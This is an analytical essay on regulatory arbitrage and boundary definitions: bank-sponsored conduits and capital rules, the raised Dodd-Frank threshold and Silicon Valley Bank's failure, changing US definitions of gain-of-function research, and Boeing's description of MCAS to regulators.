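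The type of guarantee banks chose is better evidence than the timing, because credit of every kind was booming in those years. At the start of 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of the paper. Credit guarantees, which saved no capital, covered 13 percent, and weaker guarantees covered the rest. Banks with less equity relative to their assets also sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees, but there was no such pattern among conduits with credit guarantees. If banks had wanted conduits mainly as investments, the pattern should have appeared in both. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required as much capital for conduit assets as for assets held directly, banks sponsored no conduits.

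On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, the market for conduits' paper had shrunk to $833 billion.

| Guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share that defaulted by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
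| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity, but the conduit could delay repayment | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle, partly funded by uninsured debt | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Investors with a liquidity guarantee got all their money back, as they would have with a credit guarantee. If the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost $2 billion to $5 billion. Those loss rates are assumptions, because the banks did not publish the real ones, but the split between sponsors and investors depends much less on them. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank with $1.3 billion of capital, had sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of commercial paper. It needed a bailout eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement.

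### Form and substance

The regulators had classified guarantees by their wording, but the danger depended on who would pay in a crisis. A bank that sells its loans outright no longer bears the risk, so it has a good case for holding less capital. A bank that sells them to a conduit and guarantees the conduit's debt still bears most of the risk, even though it no longer owns the loans on paper. This fits Fleischer's definition of regulatory arbitrage, and it required no concealment. The rating agency Moody's openly described the saving in capital as a benefit of such programs.

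In the same 2004 rule, the agencies applied the new charge to positions in a bank's trading book that provided liquidity "in form or in substance", partly to prevent arbitrage. But they did not apply a similar test of substance to liquidity guarantees themselves to determine whether these would in practice cover losses on bad assets.

Acharya and colleagues argue that full capital charges would probably have stopped banks from setting up conduits. They estimate that holding 8 percent capital cost a bank about 0.4 percent of the assets a year, while conduits earned about 0.1 percent. On $1 billion, the bank would have paid $4 million to earn $1 million. Under the 10 percent conversion factor of 2004, it paid only $400,000 for capital. The proposed 20 percent factor would have raised that to $800,000, still leaving a small profit. On these figures, a conduit would have broken even at a conversion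 factor of 25 percent.

The argument is weaker for the safest-looking assets because it is based on a risk weight of 100 percent. Many conduits held AAA-rated securities, which had a weight of 20 percent under the American rule. Holding $1 billion of those directly would have cost about $800,000 a year, less than the conduit earned, though the income figure comes from only two banks. American banks would also have had to satisfy the leverage ratio, which most European banks did not face. A full charge would probably have shrunk the market considerably, but it would not have corrected the separate mistake of giving mortgage securities a low risk weight.

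### Congress raises the line

The crisis led Congress to pass the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. The act required stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn, and plans for winding the bank up if it failed.

Critics had a reasonable case against the $50 billion threshold. The lawyer Satish Kini (2015) told a House committee that nothing suggested a bank with $49 billion in assets suddenly becomes a danger to the system when it reaches $51 billion. Mark Olson of the Bipartisan Policy Center objected that the threshold was fixed in dollars while the economy grew. In the record of a 2015 Senate hearing (U.S. Congress, 2015), he proposed linking such limits to GDP or to the size of the banking industry.

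In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress to spare banks like his from stricter oversight, citing the "low risk profile of our activities and business model", as quoted in Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Bank’s President Pressed Lawmakers for Weaker Banking Regulations* (2023). He proposed raising the asset threshold for that oversight to $250 billion and warned that SVB would otherwise have to divert money from lending to compliance. SVB spent more than half a million dollars on lobbying between 2015 and 2018, according to figures from the news site The Lever, as reported by The Post Millennial.

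In May 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks above $100 billion if it saw a need. SVB had just passed $50 billion in assets, according to Fortune (2023). Many other midsize banks had also lobbied for the bill, including Signature Bank, which also failed in March 2023, according to a separate Fortune (2023) article. SVB's own influence is therefore hard to isolate.

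Supporters of raising the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion had to show that banks between those sizes posed little danger to the financial system, and SVB's failure called that into question. Economic growth justified a much smaller increase. The American economy grew by a little over a third between 2010 and 2018, so indexing the threshold to growth would have raised it to just under $70 billion. The argument that the old cut-off was arbitrary applies to the new one too, since a bank with $249 billion in assets is no safer than one with $251 billion.

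### What Silicon Valley Bank avoided

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The bank took large uninsured deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

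The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own review, published that April, blame SVB's managers first, then its supervisors, and then the looser rules. The Federal Reserve also calculated how SVB would have fared under the earlier, stricter rules.

| Requirement | Under the old rules | Under the rules that applied |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2020 | 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the bank itself | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
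| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | Required; SVB about $14 billion short in February 2023 | Not yet required |
| Counting paper losses on bonds available for sale | Required; capital ratio of 10.4% at the end of 2022 | Optional; capital ratio of 12.1% |

The Federal Reserve, not Congress, made some of these changes. Before 2019, the liquidity requirement and the treatment of paper losses applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. The Federal Reserve removed the foreign exposure limit for banks of SVB's size in a 2019 rule that accompanied the new law, and SVB passed $10 billion in foreign exposure in 2020. The Federal Reserve adds that, had the old limits stayed, SVB might have kept its assets and foreign exposure below them to avoid the extra duties, which would have been another case of bunching.

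The old rules might not have saved SVB. Another $14 billion of liquid assets would have covered only a tenth of the withdrawals it faced over two days, and a capital ratio of 10.4 percent was still well above the 7 percent it needed. Neither set of rules counted paper losses on bonds that a bank says it will hold until they mature. SVB had put most of its bonds in that class, and its losses on them were about $15 billion, more than its core capital of $13.7 billion. Here too, a bank decides for itself which bonds belong in that class.

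Earlier stress tests might have given a warning, but the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years assumed low interest rates. SVB's own tests would have been more useful, because the old rules required the bank to consider dangers specific to its business. Those tests would still have depended on honest assumptions, and when SVB's internal measures showed too much risk, the bank changed the assumptions behind them instead of fully addressing it.

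### The case against blaming the rules

SVB's faults were visible without any special rule for large banks. The Congressional Research Service (2023) described the argument that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, was more likely than such a rule to catch SVB's problems with interest rates and liquidity. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk. But they rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, issued no formal finding about the weaknesses until November 2022, and had not completed a planned downgrade when the bank failed.

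The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, also emphasized supervision, finding that the supervisors' approach had not kept up with the bank's growing risks. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the report attributed less intense supervision to the looser rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Congress had removed banks in that range from the stricter standards altogether.

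In 2026 Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, hired the consultancy Starling Trust Sciences to re-examine SVB's failure. In its initial findings in September, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisory staff and unclear responsibility for decisions, but not deregulation (Law360, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*). That report mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). A second report, on November 30, drew on interviews with current and former officials. It found that supervisors had known of serious weaknesses months before the failure, and that the system's problems were not confined to particular officials or policies (CFi.CN, 2026, *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源*). Starling plans to finish early in 2027.

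None of the people who commissioned these reviews was neutral. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, criticized policies he had inherited and wanted to change. Bowman voted for the 2019 rules. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed those rules. The inspector general had less at stake, which is a reason to give that report more weight.

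Poor supervision and looser rules partly overlap as explanations for SVB's failure. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that supervisors hesitated to press large-bank standards on SVB early because policymakers had told them to reduce the burden on smaller banks. The favorable ratings SVB had earned as a smaller bank also made later downgrades harder. Narrowing the set of banks under stricter rules changed the formal requirements and apparently also changed how much supervisors thought they could demand. The evidence suggests that the narrowing delayed a response to SVB's problems, but it is too weak to show that the bank would otherwise have survived.

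### Where the lending went next

Regulators closed most of the conduit loophole after 2007. In 2009 the Basel Committee raised its conversion factor for short-term liquidity guarantees from 20 to 50 percent, twice the break-even point in the example above. American standard-setters replaced the accounting test that banks had met by selling small notes, and in January 2010 the banking agencies ended the exemption for conduit assets. By the mid-2010s, the market for conduits' commercial paper had shrunk to less than $300 billion.

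Some lending then moved outside bank regulation, as Goodhart's boundary problem predicts. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018) that lenders other than banks nearly doubled their share of new American home loans between 2007 and 2015. The paper attributed about 60 percent of that growth to heavier regulation of banks and 30 percent to better technology.

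Moving a loan to another lender does not always remove the risk from the banks. In 2013 American regulators discouraged banks from lending to companies that were already deeply in debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017) that large banks cut back and other lenders took over the business, but those lenders also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund these loans.

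The reforms proposed after SVB's failure made less progress. Barr announced that the Federal Reserve would revisit the rules for banks above $100 billion, including those on stress tests and liquidity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). In July 2023 the agencies proposed that all these banks count paper losses on bonds available for sale. They had not adopted it when Bowman took charge of supervision in June 2025.

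Banks argued, with some justification, that higher requirements would drive still more lending to private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies. This shift can be an improvement, because the funds usually have much more equity than a bank and their investors cannot withdraw overnight. Unlike conduits, they therefore take over part of the risk. The rest can return to the banks through loans to the funds. A bank that lends $1 billion directly to companies needs $80 million of capital under the 8 percent rule. If it lends the same amount to a fund's financing vehicle, and the fund's investors take the first losses, the risk weight can be as low as 20 percent and the requirement $16 million. Whether that discount is justified depends on how much the investors can lose before the bank does, which regulators failed to ask about conduits.

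## The shifting definition of gain-of-function research

Banks and lawmakers argued mostly about where to set a threshold. American officials who oversee research on dangerous pathogens have also had to decide which kinds of research to cover, and they have changed their definition several times. For years it was so narrow that almost no research was sent for the review it required. By 2025 it was broad enough to stop studies of tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually cure.

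### What the term covers

In genetics, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, as when bacteria are altered to produce human insulin. The term is narrower in debates about infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* applies it to studies in which scientists alter infectious agents or toxins to cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect more kinds of hosts. Scientists do this research to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and treatments.

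The worry about gain-of-function research is that a small number of experiments might produce a pathogen that spreads easily among people and makes many of them seriously ill. An accident or theft could then start a pandemic, while the laboratory would bear almost none of the harm. The public argument began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers voluntarily halted such work until January 2013, and new federal rules followed a month later.

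Officials have to classify an experiment before anyone knows how it will turn out. A definition must therefore rely on predictions, and experts can honestly disagree about those. The US government has used five definitions since 2014. Much of the funding at stake comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

| Rule | Operative words | What it leaves out | Who decides | What follows |
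|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route" | Everything except influenza, SARS and MERS viruses; most tests of natural viruses | The funding agency | No new money |
| HHS framework, December 2017 | "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" | Natural pathogens, surveillance, vaccine development | The funding agency refers; HHS advises | Review by HHS |
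| White House policy, May 2024 | "may pose a significant threat to public health" | Unmodified natural pathogens, from the "enhanced" class | The scientist, the institution, the agency, then the department | Review and safeguards |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes | Work without "significant societal consequences" | The funding agencies | Suspension |
| White House policy, July 2026 | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes | Most purely computational work | The scientist, the institution, the agency and a central board | A ban, or review if the danger is only potential |

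### Three proposals in five years

The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten continue. HHS lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with a framework for reviewing individual proposals. According to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be highly transmissible and virulent and able to cause significant illness or death. The pathogen counted as "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence.

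The new definition was broader than the old one in that it could apply to any pathogen, but narrower in the results it covered. Making a flu virus somewhat more harmful to mammals could be enough to fall under the pause, whereas the framework required that the resulting pathogen be likely to spread widely among people and likely to be highly virulent. The exclusions for surveillance and vaccine development applied even if the work made a pathogen more transmissible. They had a sensible rationale, since vaccine makers routinely adapt viruses to grow well in production, but they depended more on an experiment's purpose than on what it might create.

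By January 2023 HHS had reviewed only three proposals under the framework, all referred by NIH, and its recommendations were not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether anyone else should review it. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, from U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, adds that NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had funded nearly all publicly financed projects of this kind and had also screened them.

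The words "reasonably anticipated" gave the screeners little guidance. Suppose an experiment has a 10 percent chance of producing an enhanced pathogen. The framework allowed an official to read the phrase as "more likely than not" and decline to refer the proposal, or to read it as "more than a remote chance" and refer it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO asked HHS to develop a standard for the phrase and to publish more about who conducts the reviews and how.

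NIH may have made only three referrals because very few experiments met such a demanding definition, and it had some reason not to send HHS harmless ones. But outsiders could not check whether NIH was hiding dangerous work, because they had no list of the borderline proposals it had considered but not referred. GAO also warned that gaps in the policy might let relevant research escape oversight.

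The same month, the government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB (2023), proposed a broader trigger for department-level review. Work on any pathogen, even a harmless one, would need review if scientists could reasonably expect the result to be a pandemic threat. Pathogens of moderate transmissibility or virulence could qualify, and the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work would end. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times that the debate was about whether oversight should cover specific pathogens and experiments, or any research that could plausibly cause a dangerous outbreak. The board kept the words "reasonably anticipated", so its proposal still needed the standard GAO had requested.

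### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold condition

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases that pass from animals to people. In 2014 NIAID gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. This dispute is separate from the question of how COVID-19 began.

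In May 2016 NIAID warned EcoHealth that some planned experiments with hybrid viruses might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that they did not, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people and earlier work suggested that the hybrids would be less harmful than SARS. NIAID accepted this in July, on the condition that EcoHealth stop the experiments and tell NIAID at once if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it came from. When NIAID renewed the grant in 2018, it kept a similar condition and did not refer the work to HHS.

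In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the hybrids had become sicker than mice infected with the original bat virus. The two organizations and their critics drew different conclusions from this.

| | Did the definitions cover the work? | Did EcoHealth break the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | No, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected people, and the result was unexpected | Yes, by failing to report at once |
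| EcoHealth | No, for similar reasons | No, because it had reported the data in April 2018 and they did not show the specified growth |
| Critics, including the Rutgers biologist Richard Ebright | Yes, under both the pause and the 2017 framework | Yes |

The critics' argument is stronger under the pause than under the framework. The pause referred to harm in mammals, so an experiment could be covered even if nobody knew how the virus would affect people. Whether it was covered then depended largely on whether "SARS virus" included a bat relative of SARS. The framework required a likely threat to people, which the mouse results alone could not establish.

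Both sides can cite the condition. NIAID would have had no reason to specify what should happen after a tenfold increase unless it thought one was possible. But a result can be possible without being reasonably anticipated, and nobody had defined the difference. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee in 2024 that whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan depended on the definition. He said it had in the generic sense, but had not funded the kind that required special review.

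In a January 2023 audit, the HHS inspector general examined whether NIH and EcoHealth had followed their own procedures and avoided the scientific dispute. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) reported the audit's conclusion that NIH needed to improve its oversight. The audit found that NIH had recognized the risks but had not monitored the grant effectively or acted promptly when EcoHealth failed to comply. EcoHealth submitted one progress report nearly two years late. NIH had also given it little guidance on how to apply the tenfold condition, and neither organization could obtain the Wuhan laboratory's records. The auditors questioned about $89,000 of the roughly $8 million in spending they examined.

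These findings matter more for oversight than the argument about labels does. If a definition depends on predicting an experiment's results, it is sensible to add a condition that applies when the experiment turns out badly, because the condition can catch mistaken predictions. But this works only if someone measures the right thing, reports it quickly and reads the report. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, several years after the virus experiments, and in January 2025 barred the group from federal funding for five years.

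### Boston University's two arguments

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University reported on a hybrid of the original COVID-19 virus and Omicron, a later and milder variant. In one experiment, the hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, while the original virus killed 100 percent and Omicron killed none.

The university argued that it had not enhanced anything because the hybrid was less dangerous than the original virus. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) likewise criticizes headlines about a deadly new strain. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron and saw a large gain in lethality. The 2017 framework did not specify which parent to use as the baseline. The original virus is a reasonable baseline for asking whether the experiment created a worse threat than any already known. But Omicron was circulating at the time, and a more lethal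 virus that kept Omicron's ability to evade immunity could have been a new danger. The mouse results did not show whether the hybrid had both traits in people.

Boston University also made an argument that did not depend on the experiment's danger. According to Zimmer and Mueller, it said a federal committee had not vetted the experiment partly because no federal money had paid for it, although federal money had helped develop the tools. NIH objected that the university should have consulted it first. The university's own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work.

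If the university was right about the funding, the framework did not apply, no matter how dangerous the hybrid was. A laboratory can keep an experiment outside such a rule by paying for it with money the rule does not cover, which resembles the relabeling of work elsewhere. There is no evidence that Boston University chose its funding for that reason. Gerald Parker, who chaired the NSABB, said that closing the gap would probably require legislation and would be "a hard one to solve".

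### A clearer definition that barely took effect

In May 2024, the White House tried to broaden the overly narrow category. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the new policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. A pathogen had to be able to spread widely and be likely to cause moderate to severe disease, but it no longer had to be "highly" virulent. The policy also covered experiments that helped a pathogen evade existing immunity.

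The policy also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", even if they lacked high confidence that it would occur. Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The definition still left room for judgment, but an official could no longer defend waiting until a dangerous result was more likely than not.

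People on both sides of the argument liked much of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He mainly complained that the public would learn too little about the research under review. Scientists who feared that regulation would impede useful work were also largely optimistic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

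The 2024 federal policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement. NIH then rescinded its plans for implementing the policy, according to COGR, an association of research universities. The people who would have applied it therefore had almost no chance to interpret it, and nobody can know whether it would have sent enough dangerous experiments to review without sending too many harmless ones.

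### From review to prohibition

The 2025 order applied to "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it resist drugs or immunity, increasing its spread, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. A 2012 policy had used almost the same seven outcomes, but it covered only 15 named pathogens and toxins, and it required a risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The 2025 order removed that list and made the outcomes grounds for suspending funds.

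Experts quoted soon after the order called its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. They feared that it could stop studies with little risk and large benefits. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy, but the office took more than 14 months. Grant holders spent that time under a suspension, with no permanent rules yet written.

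The replacement policy, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and allows "potential" dangerous research only if a new central board has reviewed it (United States Government, 2026). A project counts as dangerous if it aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". It counts as merely potentially dangerous if it "could potentially" produce such an outcome and the same consequences.

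Whether research is banned or reviewed now depends on whether its risk is substantial or potential, but the policy does not define "substantial risk". It does define "has the potential", using the 2024 policy's wording for "reasonably anticipated". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was ambiguous. The policy's glossary supports this complaint, since it says that a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow potentially dangerous work, even though researchers need such a plan before they can do that work.

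Other terms are broad too. A biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Serious consequences can include lost agricultural trade and an "information hazard", meaning that knowledge might do harm. These terms could cover much ordinary microbiology if read strictly, but a footnote allows officials to weigh the benefits for medical treatments against the possible harm, so a lenient official could exempt a good deal of it.

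The policy does, however, fix some real faults in the old approach. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. Unlike a list, a test of consequences can cover a pathogen that nobody has yet discovered. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) justifies the ban by saying that the research can significantly endanger American lives. That is a good reason to reject some experiments, but it does not show that the definition identifies the right ones.

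The policy also relies less on self-classification than some AI laws do. Scientists still make the first judgment about whether their own proposals need review. But they must attest to that judgment in writing, their institution must certify it, and the funding agency must look for dangerous work they missed. The agency must also send the central board the scientists' answers on proposals the agency is considering, including answers that no review is needed. The board may audit up to 25 percent of those "no review" answers each year. Under the 2017 framework, HHS saw only the proposals that an agency chose to refer.

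Boston University's funding argument would carry less weight now, because an institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its work in the field against the definitions and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year, whoever pays for them. The ban still applies only to federal money. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. The policy also exempts purely computational research, even when researchers design new biological agents, unless a foreign party on a government list of concern takes part.

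### What stopped in 2025

The projects that NIH suspended under the 2025 order are the best evidence for the scientists' objection. About half of the 40 projects were related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some others studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and a more drug-resistant strain would be dangerous to anyone who caught it, so it is reasonable to review experiments that might create one. But tuberculosis spreads slowly, and a new strain is very unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic the rules were meant to prevent. The inclusion of the antibody studies is harder to explain. If half the suspended projects carried little pandemic risk, the definition poorly matched the danger that motivated it, though it may have been right to stop some of the others.

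The evidence that broad wording halts surveillance and vaccine work is weaker, since most of it is prediction. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), experts warn that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks. The 2017 exclusions that protected both kinds of work are gone. The 2026 policy includes a promise not to prohibit essential medical products and countermeasures, which should protect many vaccine projects, but no similar promise about surveillance. Collecting a virus from nature does not enhance it, so basic monitoring should be unaffected, but a scientist who wants to know whether that virus could soon evade a vaccine may need an experiment that resembles one of the seven outcomes.

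Suspension also lasted much longer than most reviews. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all the flagged projects on hold until the agency had its own rules. A year without money can end a project at a laboratory that depends on one grant, even if officials later find the work harmless.

### Too permissive or too restrictive

Lipsitch and Gronvall, who had both welcomed much of the 2024 policy, criticized its replacement. Lipsitch said the new policy could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought it was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Their shared doubts are significant because they had worried about opposite mistakes.

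The same text could have either effect, depending on how often the board audits. Suppose a review costs a laboratory $100,000 in work and delay. Falsely stating that no review is needed can bring up to five years without federal life sciences funding, which might cost the laboratory $5 million. If the board audits 25 percent of all statements that no review is needed, and nobody else checks them, the laboratory should ask for a review whenever it thinks the chance that auditors would disagree with it is above 8 percent ($100,000 divided by a quarter of $5 million). If the board audits 1 percent, the cut-off is 200 percent, so asking for a review never saves the laboratory money. The policy sets a maximum for these audits but no minimum.

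Asking whether the definition covers an experiment has also become riskier. In 2017 a referral was likely to bring delay and extra safeguards, but a reviewer may now decide that the work is banned. A scientist who fears the ban and the penalty can avoid both by dropping the experiment before submitting a proposal. Dropped experiments would not be counted as suspensions, so the count of 40 projects may understate how much work the definition has discouraged. It could also understate the policy's benefits, if some of those experiments were dangerous.

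The swing from a narrow definition to a broad one makes sense given what each institution stood to lose. NIH chose which proposals to refer under the 2017 framework, and any delays would have affected research it wanted to fund. The White House wrote the 2025 order after years of public anger over the Wuhan grant. It would be blamed for another scandal, but it would not lose a grant or a vaccine if the definition was too broad. When a narrow definition loses public trust, its replacement can therefore be just as badly matched to the danger.

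The agencies' guidance will decide much of how the new definition works. The policy gives two deadlines for that guidance, 120 days (November 17, 2026) in one passage and 180 days (January 16, 2027) in another. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for guidance in *Immediate*, its list of rule changes for them, which also recorded that the flagged projects remained paused. GAO had also recommended in 2026 that HHS publish key information about its risk reviews, having made a similar recommendation three years earlier, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

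## Boeing's description of the 737 MAX flight-control software

The US rules for certifying airliners were more stable than the definitions of risky pathogen research. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the rules called for closer review of anything new. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees decided to describe new flight-control software to outsiders as an addition to an old system. The software later played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

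### How a changed aircraft gets approved

An airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirming that its design meets safety regulations. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend the existing certificate, which usually takes less work than certifying a new aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967.

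Under the changed product rule, if the FAA finds a change significant, the parts it affects must meet the latest regulations. The manufacturer can propose exceptions, for example where compliance would be impractical or would add little to safety. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA found in July 2012 that the MAX was a "significant product level change". The requirement to meet the latest regulations therefore applied to the MAX, but Boeing sought exceptions for particular parts.

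One exception was for a system that helps pilots rank warnings when several go off at once. All Boeing's other current airliners had such a system. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". The rule allows such arguments, and the FAA accepted this one knowing that the plane would lack the system. Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

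New features get more attention because they have no service record to help engineers judge them. When FAA specialists see an unusual feature, they can require an issue paper, which sets out the problem and how to resolve it. The MAX project produced 88 issue papers, but none was specifically about the new software.

The FAA also delegates much of its work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to repeat all their work. But the representatives work for a company that gains from quick approval. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An international panel later found "undue pressures" on some of the Boeing staff who did this work, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing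 in Max Certification Report* (2019).

### What simulator training would have cost

Boeing updated the 737 because its rival Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that a new design would cost about $10 billion and that putting new engines on the 737 would cost about $3 billion. Airlines would also save money if their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX with little training.

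The FAA ranks such training from Level A, which can be as simple as reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing aimed for Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. It announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision.

In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably "due to any reason". It also promised to pay Southwest's extra training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. The House committee calculates that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under the first promise. That total assumes that simulator training would have counted as a failure of interchangeability, and it includes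 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without those aircraft, it is about $280 million.

The payment alone would not have ruined the program, since the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. Boeing may have worried more about delay. In January 2020 only 34 full-motion MAX simulators existed worldwide, and Southwest had three of them for nearly 10,000 pilots. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, had warned in 2015 that any training requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because they could not get enough simulator time.

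### What the software did

The MAX's larger engines did not fit under the wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to rise in certain maneuvers, which could cause the wings to stall, or lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any input from the pilots.

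Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push it down repeatedly. Boeing had put a safer version of MCAS on a refueling tanker for the US Air Force.

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One |
| Nose-down commands | Once per activation | Repeatedly |
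| Power over the stabilizer | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees at a time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer |

### "An addition to Speed Trim"

The 737 already had a speed trim system, which also moved the stabilizer automatically. In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed whether to treat MCAS as part of it. An entry in the company's compliance database described the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. The entry recommended looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the software under "revised speed trim".

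An email of June 7 summarized the outcome. If Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Employees would keep using the name internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim". They chose this description partly to limit the FAA's scrutiny. They checked the plan with one of the authorized representatives, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, and the representative agreed to it.

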